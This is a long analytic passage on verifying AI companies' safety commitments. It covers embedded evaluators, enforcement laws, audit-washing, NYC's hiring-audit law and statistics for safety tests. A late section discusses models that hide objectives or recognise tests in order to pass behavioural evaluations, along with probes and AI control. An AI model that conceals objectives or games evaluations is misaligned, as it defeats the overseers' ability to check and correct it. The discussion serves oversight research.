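| Continuing, employee-like access | "We will stop training within 24 hours of a failed test" | Systems outside the agreement, and staff who are afraid to talk | METR at Anthropic since October 2026 |

The table's middle columns are most useful when read from right to left. The reader starts with what could hide a breach, finds the lowest level of access that would expose it, and then checks whether the document grants anyone that access. Checking the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the thresholds requires at least internal access, which the Seoul text does not promise to any outsider.

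### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to hosting a team of them as the first step in a wider plan to slow AI development. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' authority, because bank supervisors have legal powers, while the evaluators would be there at the company's invitation.

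Anthropic has begun to keep the promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team had started getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company said evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, and that Anthropic could require them to redact some sensitive findings.

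"Employee-like" would not pass the clairvoyance test. A receptionist and the head of training are both employees, but they have access to very different files. A firmer promise would list the systems that the evaluators may use without asking and commit the company to announcing any change to the list.

The first results came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

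Outsiders therefore learned what METR concluded but could follow only part of its reasoning. In the pilot earlier that year, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The public could thus check less of what METR said once METR had seen more. This can happen without bad faith, because an assessor who looks deeper will find more trade secrets, and rivals would most like to have evidence about how to speed up AI research. But the company under assessment should not be the only judge of what to remove. A second reader with no stake, such as a regulator, could compare the redacted and unredacted versions.

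Critics say OpenAI's version gives less access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, answered Anthropic's pledge on 12 September by pledging to do the same. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and the research company Goodfire, for a first phase of embedded assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog thezvi, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord that AI companies had signed, and did not mention Altman's pledge. That pledge may yet be kept if the first phase leads to fuller access, but it apparently had no deadline, so nobody can say when it will have been broken.

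### Evaluators and the people who talk to them

An evaluator with access to a company's offices and systems still needs employees to explain which files matter. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported both sides of the dispute.

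OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

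Both accounts could be partly right, because someone can break a rule about sensitive information during a conversation that the job requires. An outsider can't tell from this case whether OpenAI punishes candour without seeing the policy, the messages to METR and how OpenAI had treated similar messages from other people.

Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who read about them may answer METR's questions more cautiously, and METR cannot see what they leave out. A company that wants its evaluators to succeed can write down what staff may tell evaluators and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those rules.

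In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) recalled that Google had dismissed internal researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its products. They concluded that employees and hired auditors are limited in how honestly they can describe a system when the company wants something else said. They also compared audits in other fields, such as finance and health, by who chooses the auditor, who pays, what access and legal protection the auditor has, and what must happen after the report.

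The law only partly protects staff who report a breach. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It does not include private evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require outside checks that AI developers now accept voluntarily. Under the July text, every "large" developer would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a government-licensed verification organisation.

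The licensed verifier would carry out an "ongoing assessment" and report to the government and the company simultaneously, at least every six months. The company would have to provide unredacted records, systems and staff on request. The verifier would have to describe any serious limit on its access, and a government official could review redactions in the public version. These arrangements would provide the second reader that was missing in October.

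Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, described the bill as requiring companies to embed outside evaluators. The July text is weaker in one respect, because access on request helps only an assessor who knows what to ask for. A visiting assessor would have to think to ask about a failed test that an embedded evaluator might hear about by chance.

The verifier would judge whether a company had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The clairvoyant could not apply that definition, because it requires weighing benefits such as cures for disease against a chance of disaster. But the bill at least assigns that judgment to someone outside the company.

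A company that refused access could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and each further day of refusal would count as a new violation. The same rate would apply to a large developer that broke its own framework. The duty to repair what the verifier finds is less definite, because the bill leaves the question of when repairs are compulsory to later regulations. The company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend work on the model.

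Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She wanted measures including mandatory fixes and a clear division of responsibilities to keep evaluation from becoming a "checkbox exercise".

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July, and it was referred to two House committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one of the bill's sponsors wanted a committee vote in September and new wording on containing AI systems. OpenAI backed the bill in September. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, so the details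 above may change.

The bill could also remove existing protections. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version would displace SB 53 and contains no protection for whistleblowers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the earlier discussion draft borrowed whistleblower provisions from another bill. A verifier with a right to question staff would learn less if those staff could be fired for answering.

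### Fines in California and Europe

SB 53 makes a company's own published framework enforceable if the company develops the largest models and has more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If such a company fails to follow its framework, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. The law also forbids materially false statements about compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

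SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a company uses an untested model for 60 days, a court might find one violation, 60, or one for each missing safeguard. It is also unclear how a court would interpret an ambiguous framework like the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a campaign group that spots a breach can complain but not sue. Because SB 53 requires no outside audit, the state may depend on leaks, incidents and the company's own reports to find breaches.

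The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show that they have done so by following the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice. A company that signs the code agrees to write a safety framework with specified contents and send it, along with reports on its models, to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can also demand information and examine models itself. Under the Act's timetable, it has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

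In Europe, a vague framework protects a company less, because the company must meet the underlying duty whatever its framework says. The weakness is that much of the evidence goes to the AI Office, and the public may get only summaries.

### What a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a penalty deters a rational offender only if the expected cost of the offence exceeds the gain. If p is the chance of being caught and F is the fine, a fine deters gains G for which

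G < p × F.

With a 50 per cent chance of detection and a fine of $1 million, the expected cost of a breach is $500,000. A company that cared only about money would break any promise that cost more than that to keep. The smallest company that SB 53 covers in full takes in about $1.4 million a day, so $500,000 is roughly nine hours of its revenue. If skipping a safety test let that company release a model two weeks early, and a tenth of its revenue in those weeks depended on the new model, it would gain about $1.9 million. The fine is capped at $1 million, so even certain detection would not deter it.

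| Chance of detection | Penalty | Gains it would deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $1 million, once | Below $100,000 |
| 50 per cent | $1 million, once | Below $500,000 |
| 50 per cent | $1 million a day for 90 days | Below $45 million |
| 50 per cent | 3 per cent of a $20 billion turnover | Below $300 million |

The table assumes that a company that is caught always pays the maximum. In practice, the attorney general must also decide to sue, and must win. If the chance of each is 50%, the $500,000 falls to $125,000.

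Other costs are probably larger than the fine. A company caught breaking a promise may lose customers and employees, and face lawsuits and stricter laws. These losses begin when the public finds out, whether or not a court ever rules. Let R be the damage to reputation, L the other legal costs and q the chance that detection ends in a fine. The company then gains nothing from a breach if

G < p × (R + L + qF).

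Suppose R is $5 million, L is $2 million and q is 40 per cent. With the same 50 per cent chance of detection, the threshold rises to $3.7 million, and the fine accounts for only $200,000 of it. The figures are invented, but with a fine this small the conclusion barely depends on them. Most of the deterrence comes from publicity, so the right to redact an evaluator's report, which gives its holder some control over publicity, matters more than it looks. An injunction, which the FRONTIER Act would let the government seek, is also a bigger threat than the fine, because it can hold up a product worth billions.

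This calculation leaves out conscience, and people at AI companies may keep a promise because they made it. A small fine can even weaken that motive. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Israel that began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness rose sharply, apparently because parents now saw it as something they could buy. Companies differ from parents, but a company's managers might also come to treat a $1 million fine as the price of missing a test.

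### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

If fines give a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, frameworks should become vaguer once breaches carry fines. SB 53 has now been in force long enough for a first check of whether they have.

Two cases fit the prediction. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate, thinner document, and OpenAI complies through its Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remain voluntary.

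But companies wrote vague promises before anyone could fine them, as the Seoul commitments of 2024 show. Anthropic also dropped its general pause from a policy the law did not enforce. And the law has made some wording stricter, since OpenAI's governance framework covers much smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework does.

The evidence from 2026 therefore supports only the narrower claim that companies move their more demanding promises out of the enforceable document. Two companies are too few to prove even that, and both were rewriting their policies for other reasons. A better test would count the promises with breach conditions in the enforceable and voluntary documents of every company that SB 53 covers, before and after January 2026.

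Lawmakers can reduce the problem by setting a minimum for what a framework must contain, so that vagueness is itself a violation. The EU's Code does this for its signatories. The FRONTIER Act would give a new official at the Department of Commerce 180 days to write the requirements (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Until those are written, nobody can tell how demanding the minimum would be.

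### Promises that cost nothing to keep

A company may also respond to enforcement by making promises that are precise but trivial, like the monthly safety newsletter. A reader can spot these by asking what the company would do differently without the promise. If it already publishes its test results within a week, a 30-day deadline changes nothing now, though it would stop the company from taking longer than 30 days in the future.

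The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why cost matters to an observer who cannot see someone's real qualities. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they may learn something from a degree if less able people find it much harder to earn. Applied to AI, suppose a company gains B from being trusted. Keeping a certain promise costs a careful company c and a careless one k. The promise separates the two if

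c < B < k,

because then only the careful company finds it worth making. Say that trust is worth $10 million. A newsletter costs either company a few thousand dollars, so both will publish one. A promise to stop training whenever an outside laboratory finds a serious fault might cost a careful company $2 million and a careless one $30 million, because the laboratory would find more faults there. Only the careful company would make that promise, provided that somebody would catch the careless one if it made the promise and then ignored the laboratory.

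The useful promises are the ones that cost less for a company that is already behaving well than for one that is not. A $50 million donation to a university costs a careful company as much as a careless one, so it shows that the donor has the money but not that it is careful.

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) applies the idea of costly signals to AI and distinguishes them by when the sender bears the cost. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing or illegal to break, and then it bears the cost only if it backs down. It can spend money at the start, for example by building a secure data centre, or commit resources continually, as OpenAI does when it uses computing power for monitoring. Some early costs shrink later, as when a safety tool turns out to make the product more reliable. A public promise is worth little if the company can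 quietly break or change it, so its value depends on whether others would detect a breach and on the rules for amendment. Money already spent is a more believable signal, but it does not stop the company from changing course later.

By this standard, a promise to host embedded evaluators is fairly informative. A company with good records and working safeguards loses some time and privacy, while a careless company risks having outsiders discover what it has been hiding. The right to redact narrows that difference, because a careless company could let the evaluators in and then delete their findings. METR's right to announce that a redaction affected its conclusions restores some of the difference, because a company that hid a serious failure would at least have to let METR say that something important was missing.

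## Checking whether an audit or evaluation could have been failed

An evaluator with full access to a company and complete freedom to publish can still run a test that nobody would fail. When a proposal relies on an audit or evaluation, the reader needs to know what result would have counted as failing, and how likely that result was if something was wrong.

Suppose the company behind the 30-day pledge hires a firm to audit its "commitment to responsible testing". The auditor interviews three managers, confirms that a testing policy exists and issues a certificate. A company with bad tests would have received the same certificate, so the certificate is no evidence that this company's tests are good.

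### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using a weak or ill-defined audit to give assurance that the audit does not support. Like ethics-washing, it lets a company claim credit for work it has not done. Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, warned that AI auditing would become audit-washing without clearer standards and more independent auditors.

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes a privacy review of Google that seems to have been almost impossible to fail. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to get an outside assessment. The assessor measures the company against its own goals, whereas an auditor would use a standard set by someone else. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, even though courts had ruled against the company several times during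 the period covered, including in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

Facebook's civil rights audit had a different problem, which was that no standard defined a pass and nobody had agreed what would follow from a bad result. In 2018 the company commissioned Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace to examine its record. They were plainly willing to report bad news. Their harsh 89-page report of July 2020 described Facebook's decisions to leave up certain posts by President Trump as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them.

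Goodman and Trehu organised their analysis around who conducts an audit, what it examines, why and how. A reader with a proposal in hand can turn these into five questions:

1. Who does the audit, and what else ties them to the company?
2. What standard do they apply, and who wrote it?
3. What can they see?
4. Who pays them, and can the payer pick someone else next year?
5. What do they publish, especially if the result is bad?

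In 2022 Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people involved in algorithmic auditing and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommended compulsory independent audits against clearly defined standards, disclosure of the main findings, and some formal evaluation of auditors. Auditors would profit from compulsory audits, so their support for that idea should count for less than any support they give to being evaluated, which would make their work harder.

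Clear standards can also go out of date. David Manheim and colleagues argued in a 2025 article that publishing more standards for AI audits could do harm, because auditors would face many inconsistent documents that soon became outdated. They proposed a permanent board to write and keep revising the standards, drawing on precedents from accounting, aviation and other industries. A board would help with the second question, as long as the companies under audit did not control its membership.

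### A bias audit with no pass mark

New York City has run the longest public experiment with compulsory algorithm audits. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies applicants for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

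The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

In a worked example from the city's rules, the tool selected 215 of 412 white men (52.2 per cent) and 95 of 226 Black men (42.0 per cent), so the impact ratio for Black men is 42.0 ÷ 52.2, or about 0.81. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory and deserves investigation.

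Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explained in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 complies just as fully as one whose tool has a ratio of 1. It can break the law by having no audit, but it cannot break this law by getting a terrible result. (Other laws still forbid discrimination, and a rejected applicant could use a published ratio of 0.3 as evidence in court.)

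The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In the city's example, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.79 for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. The auditor could have omitted them because they are 0.7 per cent of the applicants. The exemption is reasonable because selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to about 0.90, and a ratio that changes so much with one selection is weak evidence either way. But it also means that the audit can provide the least information about the smallest groups.

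| Question | Answer under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|
| Who audits? | Someone impartial who did not help to make or use the tool and has no job or significant financial interest with the employer or vendor; the city keeps no list of approved auditors |
| What standard? | A prescribed calculation with no pass mark |
| What can they see? | Records of past candidates or, if these are too few, test data, for which the city has set no requirements |
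| Who pays? | Normally the employer or the vendor |
| What do they publish? | The employer posts a summary on its own website |

The law is fairly strict about who may audit, and the calculation is clear enough for two auditors with the same data to get the same answer. Its weakness is in what happens before and after the calculation.

### How employers can decide that they are not covered

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

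Suppose an employer combines a tool's score, an interview and a work sample, each counting for a third, and never lets the score overrule the rest. The law does not apply, because the score has no more weight than the interview. If the employer raised the score's weight to 40 per cent and cut the others to 30 each, the law would apply to the same software. The law firm Fisher Phillips has called this a loophole. Howard's clairvoyant could apply the definition with little trouble, but a job applicant can't, because only the employer knows the weights.

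*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, measured which audit reports and notices a job applicant could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents from 391 employers, chosen at random from a longer list, mostly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates. The students had up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

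Wright and colleagues found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had reports and 12 had notices. The study could not show that the roughly 95 per cent of employers without an audit report were breaking the law. An employer without one may have used no such tool, decided that its tool was out of scope, been waiting for an auditor, or posted the report where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether anyone has broken the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

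Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fell below that threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

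Selective publication could make nearly all published audits look good even if half of all tools were biased. If 50 audited tools had good ratios and 50 had bad ones, and employers published 40 per cent of the good results and 2 per cent of the bad ones, the public would see 20 good reports and one bad one. The published audits would be misleading as a group even if each one were accurate.

An employer with a bad result may also save money by hiding it. The law's penalties run to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Their data fit this explanation, but they could not prove that employers were withholding bad results to save money.

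The study covered only the law's first months and mostly employers of graduates. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

### What the city's own checks missed

A regulator with the power to question employers could find out which ones the law covered. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement over the law's first two years. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed the public postings of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

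The department relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reported that it had received only two in the period. Few applicants can have known they had anything to complain about. Even those who did might not have got through, because the city's hotline misrouted 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools. In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the city council that the department had not received "a significant number" of complaints, and acknowledged that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

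The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and enforcement may now be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November briefing, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But the duties in Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), an August summary, are still the yearly audit, the posted summary and the notice. Tougher enforcement will expose more missing audits, but there will still be no audit result that counts as failing.

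Since January 2026, Illinois has treated the use of AI in employment decisions as a civil rights violation if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. An employer can fail that standard, but someone has to discover the effect first. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no bias audits. It lets courts consider an employer's own bias testing when someone sues, so employers will have a reason to run tests that could withstand an opponent's questions.

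### Severe tests

Popper thought that a theory earns credit by surviving serious attempts to refute it. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo made this idea more precise in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). On her account, a claim has passed a severe test if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. If nobody has done anything that could have revealed a flaw, the absence of a known flaw is not evidence for the claim.

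How severe a test is depends on the claim being tested. A set of hacking exercises might severely test the claim that a model can't break into a bank's network, but provide no evidence about whether it gives dangerous medical advice.

Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 30 per cent of the time. Then a dangerous model still passes 70 per cent of the time, and the headline "model passes safety test" would be true of 70 out of every 100 dangerous models. How much should a pass reassure anyone? If r is the chance that the model was dangerous before the test, d is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and safe models always pass, the chance that a model is dangerous after passing is

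r(1 − d) ÷ [r(1 − d) + (1 − r)].

With a starting chance of 20 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Dangerous models the test catches | Chance that a model is dangerous after it passes |
|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 1.2 per cent |

Passing the weak test is only slight evidence that a model is safe. Passing nine different tests of that strength would be much better evidence, because a dangerous model would pass all nine only about 4 per cent of the time (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04) if the tests miss dangers independently. Running one test nine times may miss the same danger every time.

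Auditors rarely report what share of faults they would catch, but they can estimate it. One way is to plant faults and see whether inspectors find them, as airports do with fake weapons. Researchers have tried this with AI by giving a model a hidden objective and asking several teams to uncover it. Comparing two inspections of the same thing also gives a rough estimate. If all 17 potential problems the Comptroller found were real, and the one the city found was among them, the city's review caught about 6 per cent of them.

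### Zero failures in 300 trials

Evaluators often report that a model misbehaved in none of their trials. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent.

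When a system passes every trial, statisticians can estimate the highest failure rate consistent with that result by dividing 3 by the number of trials, a shortcut called the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the true failure rate may well be zero, but at 95 per cent confidence it could be as high as about 1 per cent, or 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take about three million clean trials.

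Even the 1 per cent figure depends on the trials being independent and resembling real use. If the testers wrote ten requests and reworded each one 30 times, and the model treats all rewordings alike, they have in effect run ten trials, and the upper bound rises to about 26 per cent. Users who want to cause harm will also keep trying new approaches until one works, so their requests will not resemble a random sample.

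A bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate is good enough for many purposes. If a shop's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours once in a hundred conversations, the shop has a small problem. Whether a test was adequate therefore depends on how much harm one failure would do, so a report should give the number of trials as well as the number of failures.

### Can tests show that something is absent?

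No number of failed break-ins proves that a model can't hack. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argued in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that this problem is worse for some of the most important claims.

They observed that laws and policies increasingly call for evidence that a model lacks some dangerous property, such as a hidden objective. Most of the available evidence comes from behavioural tests, which record how a model responds to set tasks. But a model that conceals an objective throughout the tests produces the same record as a model that never had one. Behavioural tests have a detection rate of zero for a model that conceals its objective perfectly, so a pass leaves the probability of danger unchanged, as in the top row of the table above. More generally, any evaluation of a model's behaviour provides weaker evidence if the model can recognise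 tests.

Seth and Sankarapu still thought behavioural tests were often adequate for claims about bias, robustness, or a narrow ability that testers can define and measure. New York's impact ratios are behavioural evidence of this kind, and the problem with them comes from the law's design.

Their account of what the laws demand is less well supported than their reasoning. They compiled 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, but checked only four against the original text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also acknowledged that a company can often satisfy the letter of a law with documents and its own statements. For example, a developer can comply with California's SB 53 without proving that any model has no hidden objectives. The greater danger is that readers take a company's paperwork as proof of something nobody tested.

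One possible remedy is a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that uses a model's internal activity to predict, for instance, whether an answer is deceptive. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught between 95 and 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. But deception may be rare in ordinary use. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, a probe that catches 95 per cent of deceptive answers would flag 95 of them in every 100,000 answers, along with 999 honest ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. Outside evaluators also seldom have the access needed to run such probes.

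Seth and Sankarapu thought the strongest objection to their proposal was that probes could give false assurance too, because a probe may detect something that merely accompanies deception. They therefore proposed a trial scheme that combines three kinds of internal evidence. The verifier or an independent body would set minimum scores in advance, and the contract between company and verifier could raise but not lower them. The verifier would publish the outcome even if the company's results did not hold up. A company could fail this audit whether or not the probes prove reliable, though parts of the audit are feasible today only for models much smaller than the leading ones.

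The best reply to the argument against behavioural testing is to accept its logic but deny that anyone needs to prove a model has no hidden objectives. A bank counts the tills, requires two signatures for large withdrawals, and sometimes checks whether these controls would catch a thief, all without establishing that none of its cashiers wants to steal. An AI company could likewise assume that its model is trying to cause harm and test whether its monitoring would stop it. Researchers call this approach AI control. A company can test its safeguards severely by having a skilled team, or a model instructed to misbehave, try to get past them.

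Seth and Sankarapu answered that control limits the danger only while the safeguards hold, and that laws often set requirements for the model itself. The first point is serious, because a test with a pretend attacker may reveal little about a model that is cleverer than the attacker, and a company can't monitor a model it has let others download. But the argument for control seems to succeed for a model that the company runs on its own computers. On the second point, lawmakers can change the requirements. "Your safeguards must stop these attacks" is a better requirement than "your model must have no hidden objectives", because a company can be caught failing it.

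Seth and Sankarapu also listed findings that would change their minds, which few position papers do. One is that, within two or three years, evaluators "routinely" catch hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone. They would need to define how often counts as "routinely" for this to be checked, but a reader could propose a number and a date.

### What an honest report would claim

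An auditor who accepts these limits can still write a useful report. This one, with invented figures, concerns a model's willingness to help with cyberattacks:

> Between 1 and 12 March we sent version 4 of the model 300 separate requests for help with a cyberattack, drawn at random from requests that real users had made. It helped with none of them. If future requests resemble these, it probably helps with fewer than 1 in 100. To check our methods, we ran all our tests on 20 models that another team had secretly made dangerous, and we caught 6. We did not see the model's training data. The company paid us and removed two paragraphs from this report, neither of which affected our findings. We can't say whether the model has hidden objectives.

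The report answers most of the five questions in passing, and its most valuable sentence is the one about the 20 planted models. It gives a detection rate of around 30 per cent, though with so few models the true rate could plausibly be from about 12 to 54 per cent. A company may dislike paying for a report that includes such a result, but it could pay for better tests and try to detect 18 out of 20 next year.

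The company's press release would probably shorten the report to "independent experts found no dangerous behaviour". This would be accurate but would omit the 14 dangerous models that the same experts failed to catch. If the full report doesn't say how many the experts missed either, the reader can ask the auditor what share of real faults the tests would have found. An auditor who has never tried to measure that share doesn't know how much evidence a pass provides.

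## Scoring proposals and scoring whether they were kept

Suppose one AI company makes ten promises with clear breach conditions and keeps six. Another makes a single promise, to post a monthly safety newsletter, and keeps it. The first company wrote the better document, even though it kept only 60 per cent of its promises and the second kept 100 per cent. A combined score would hide this difference, so the last check gives one score for the text and another for whether its promises were kept.

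A reader can score a document on the day it appears, but scoring conduct takes time and evidence, and the two scores can differ widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, gives the example of xAI. The company promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the report in which developers normally publish them. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute rated companies' whistleblowing policies separately from their records. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising it.

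### Grading the document

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria for evaluating frontier safety frameworks. Graders mark a framework from A to F on each criterion, using 21 more specific indicators.

| Group | Criterion | What the grader asks |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Is there good evidence that following the framework would keep risks acceptable? |
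| Effectiveness | Robustness | Would it still work if some tests or safeguards failed? |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Is the company able to do what it promises? |
| Adherence | Compliance | Does somebody have the duty and the incentive to make staff follow it? |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do those staff have enough resources and independence? |
| Assurance | Transparency | Is the text clear and complete enough to judge? |
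| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do outsiders review the framework and audit its use? |

Most of these criteria concern whether a framework would work, which is a broader question than whether anyone could tell if the company broke it. A company that clearly promised to run a useless test could earn an A for transparency and an F for credibility.

Alaga and colleagues suggested three ways to collect the grades. Experts could fill in a survey or take part in a Delphi study, in which they grade, discuss their reasons and grade again. Auditors could use the rubric with access to confidential files. An audit would assess adherence best, because a published text doesn't show whether the safety staff have enough money, but the company would have to cooperate. Alaga and colleagues admitted that graders might struggle to separate the middle grades, and they did not grade any real framework.

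Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria to score the twelve companies that had published frameworks under the Seoul commitments. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four areas that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them and deciding how much is acceptable, reducing them, and governance. Each criterion has a checklist and a scale from 0 to 100 per cent.

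Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. The median was 18, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would reach 51 per cent. The gap between the median and this combined best was widest in governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the combined best was 75. Companies could close much of that gap by copying each other, or by borrowing practices such as board risk committees from banking. In risk analysis the combined best was only 28 per cent, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

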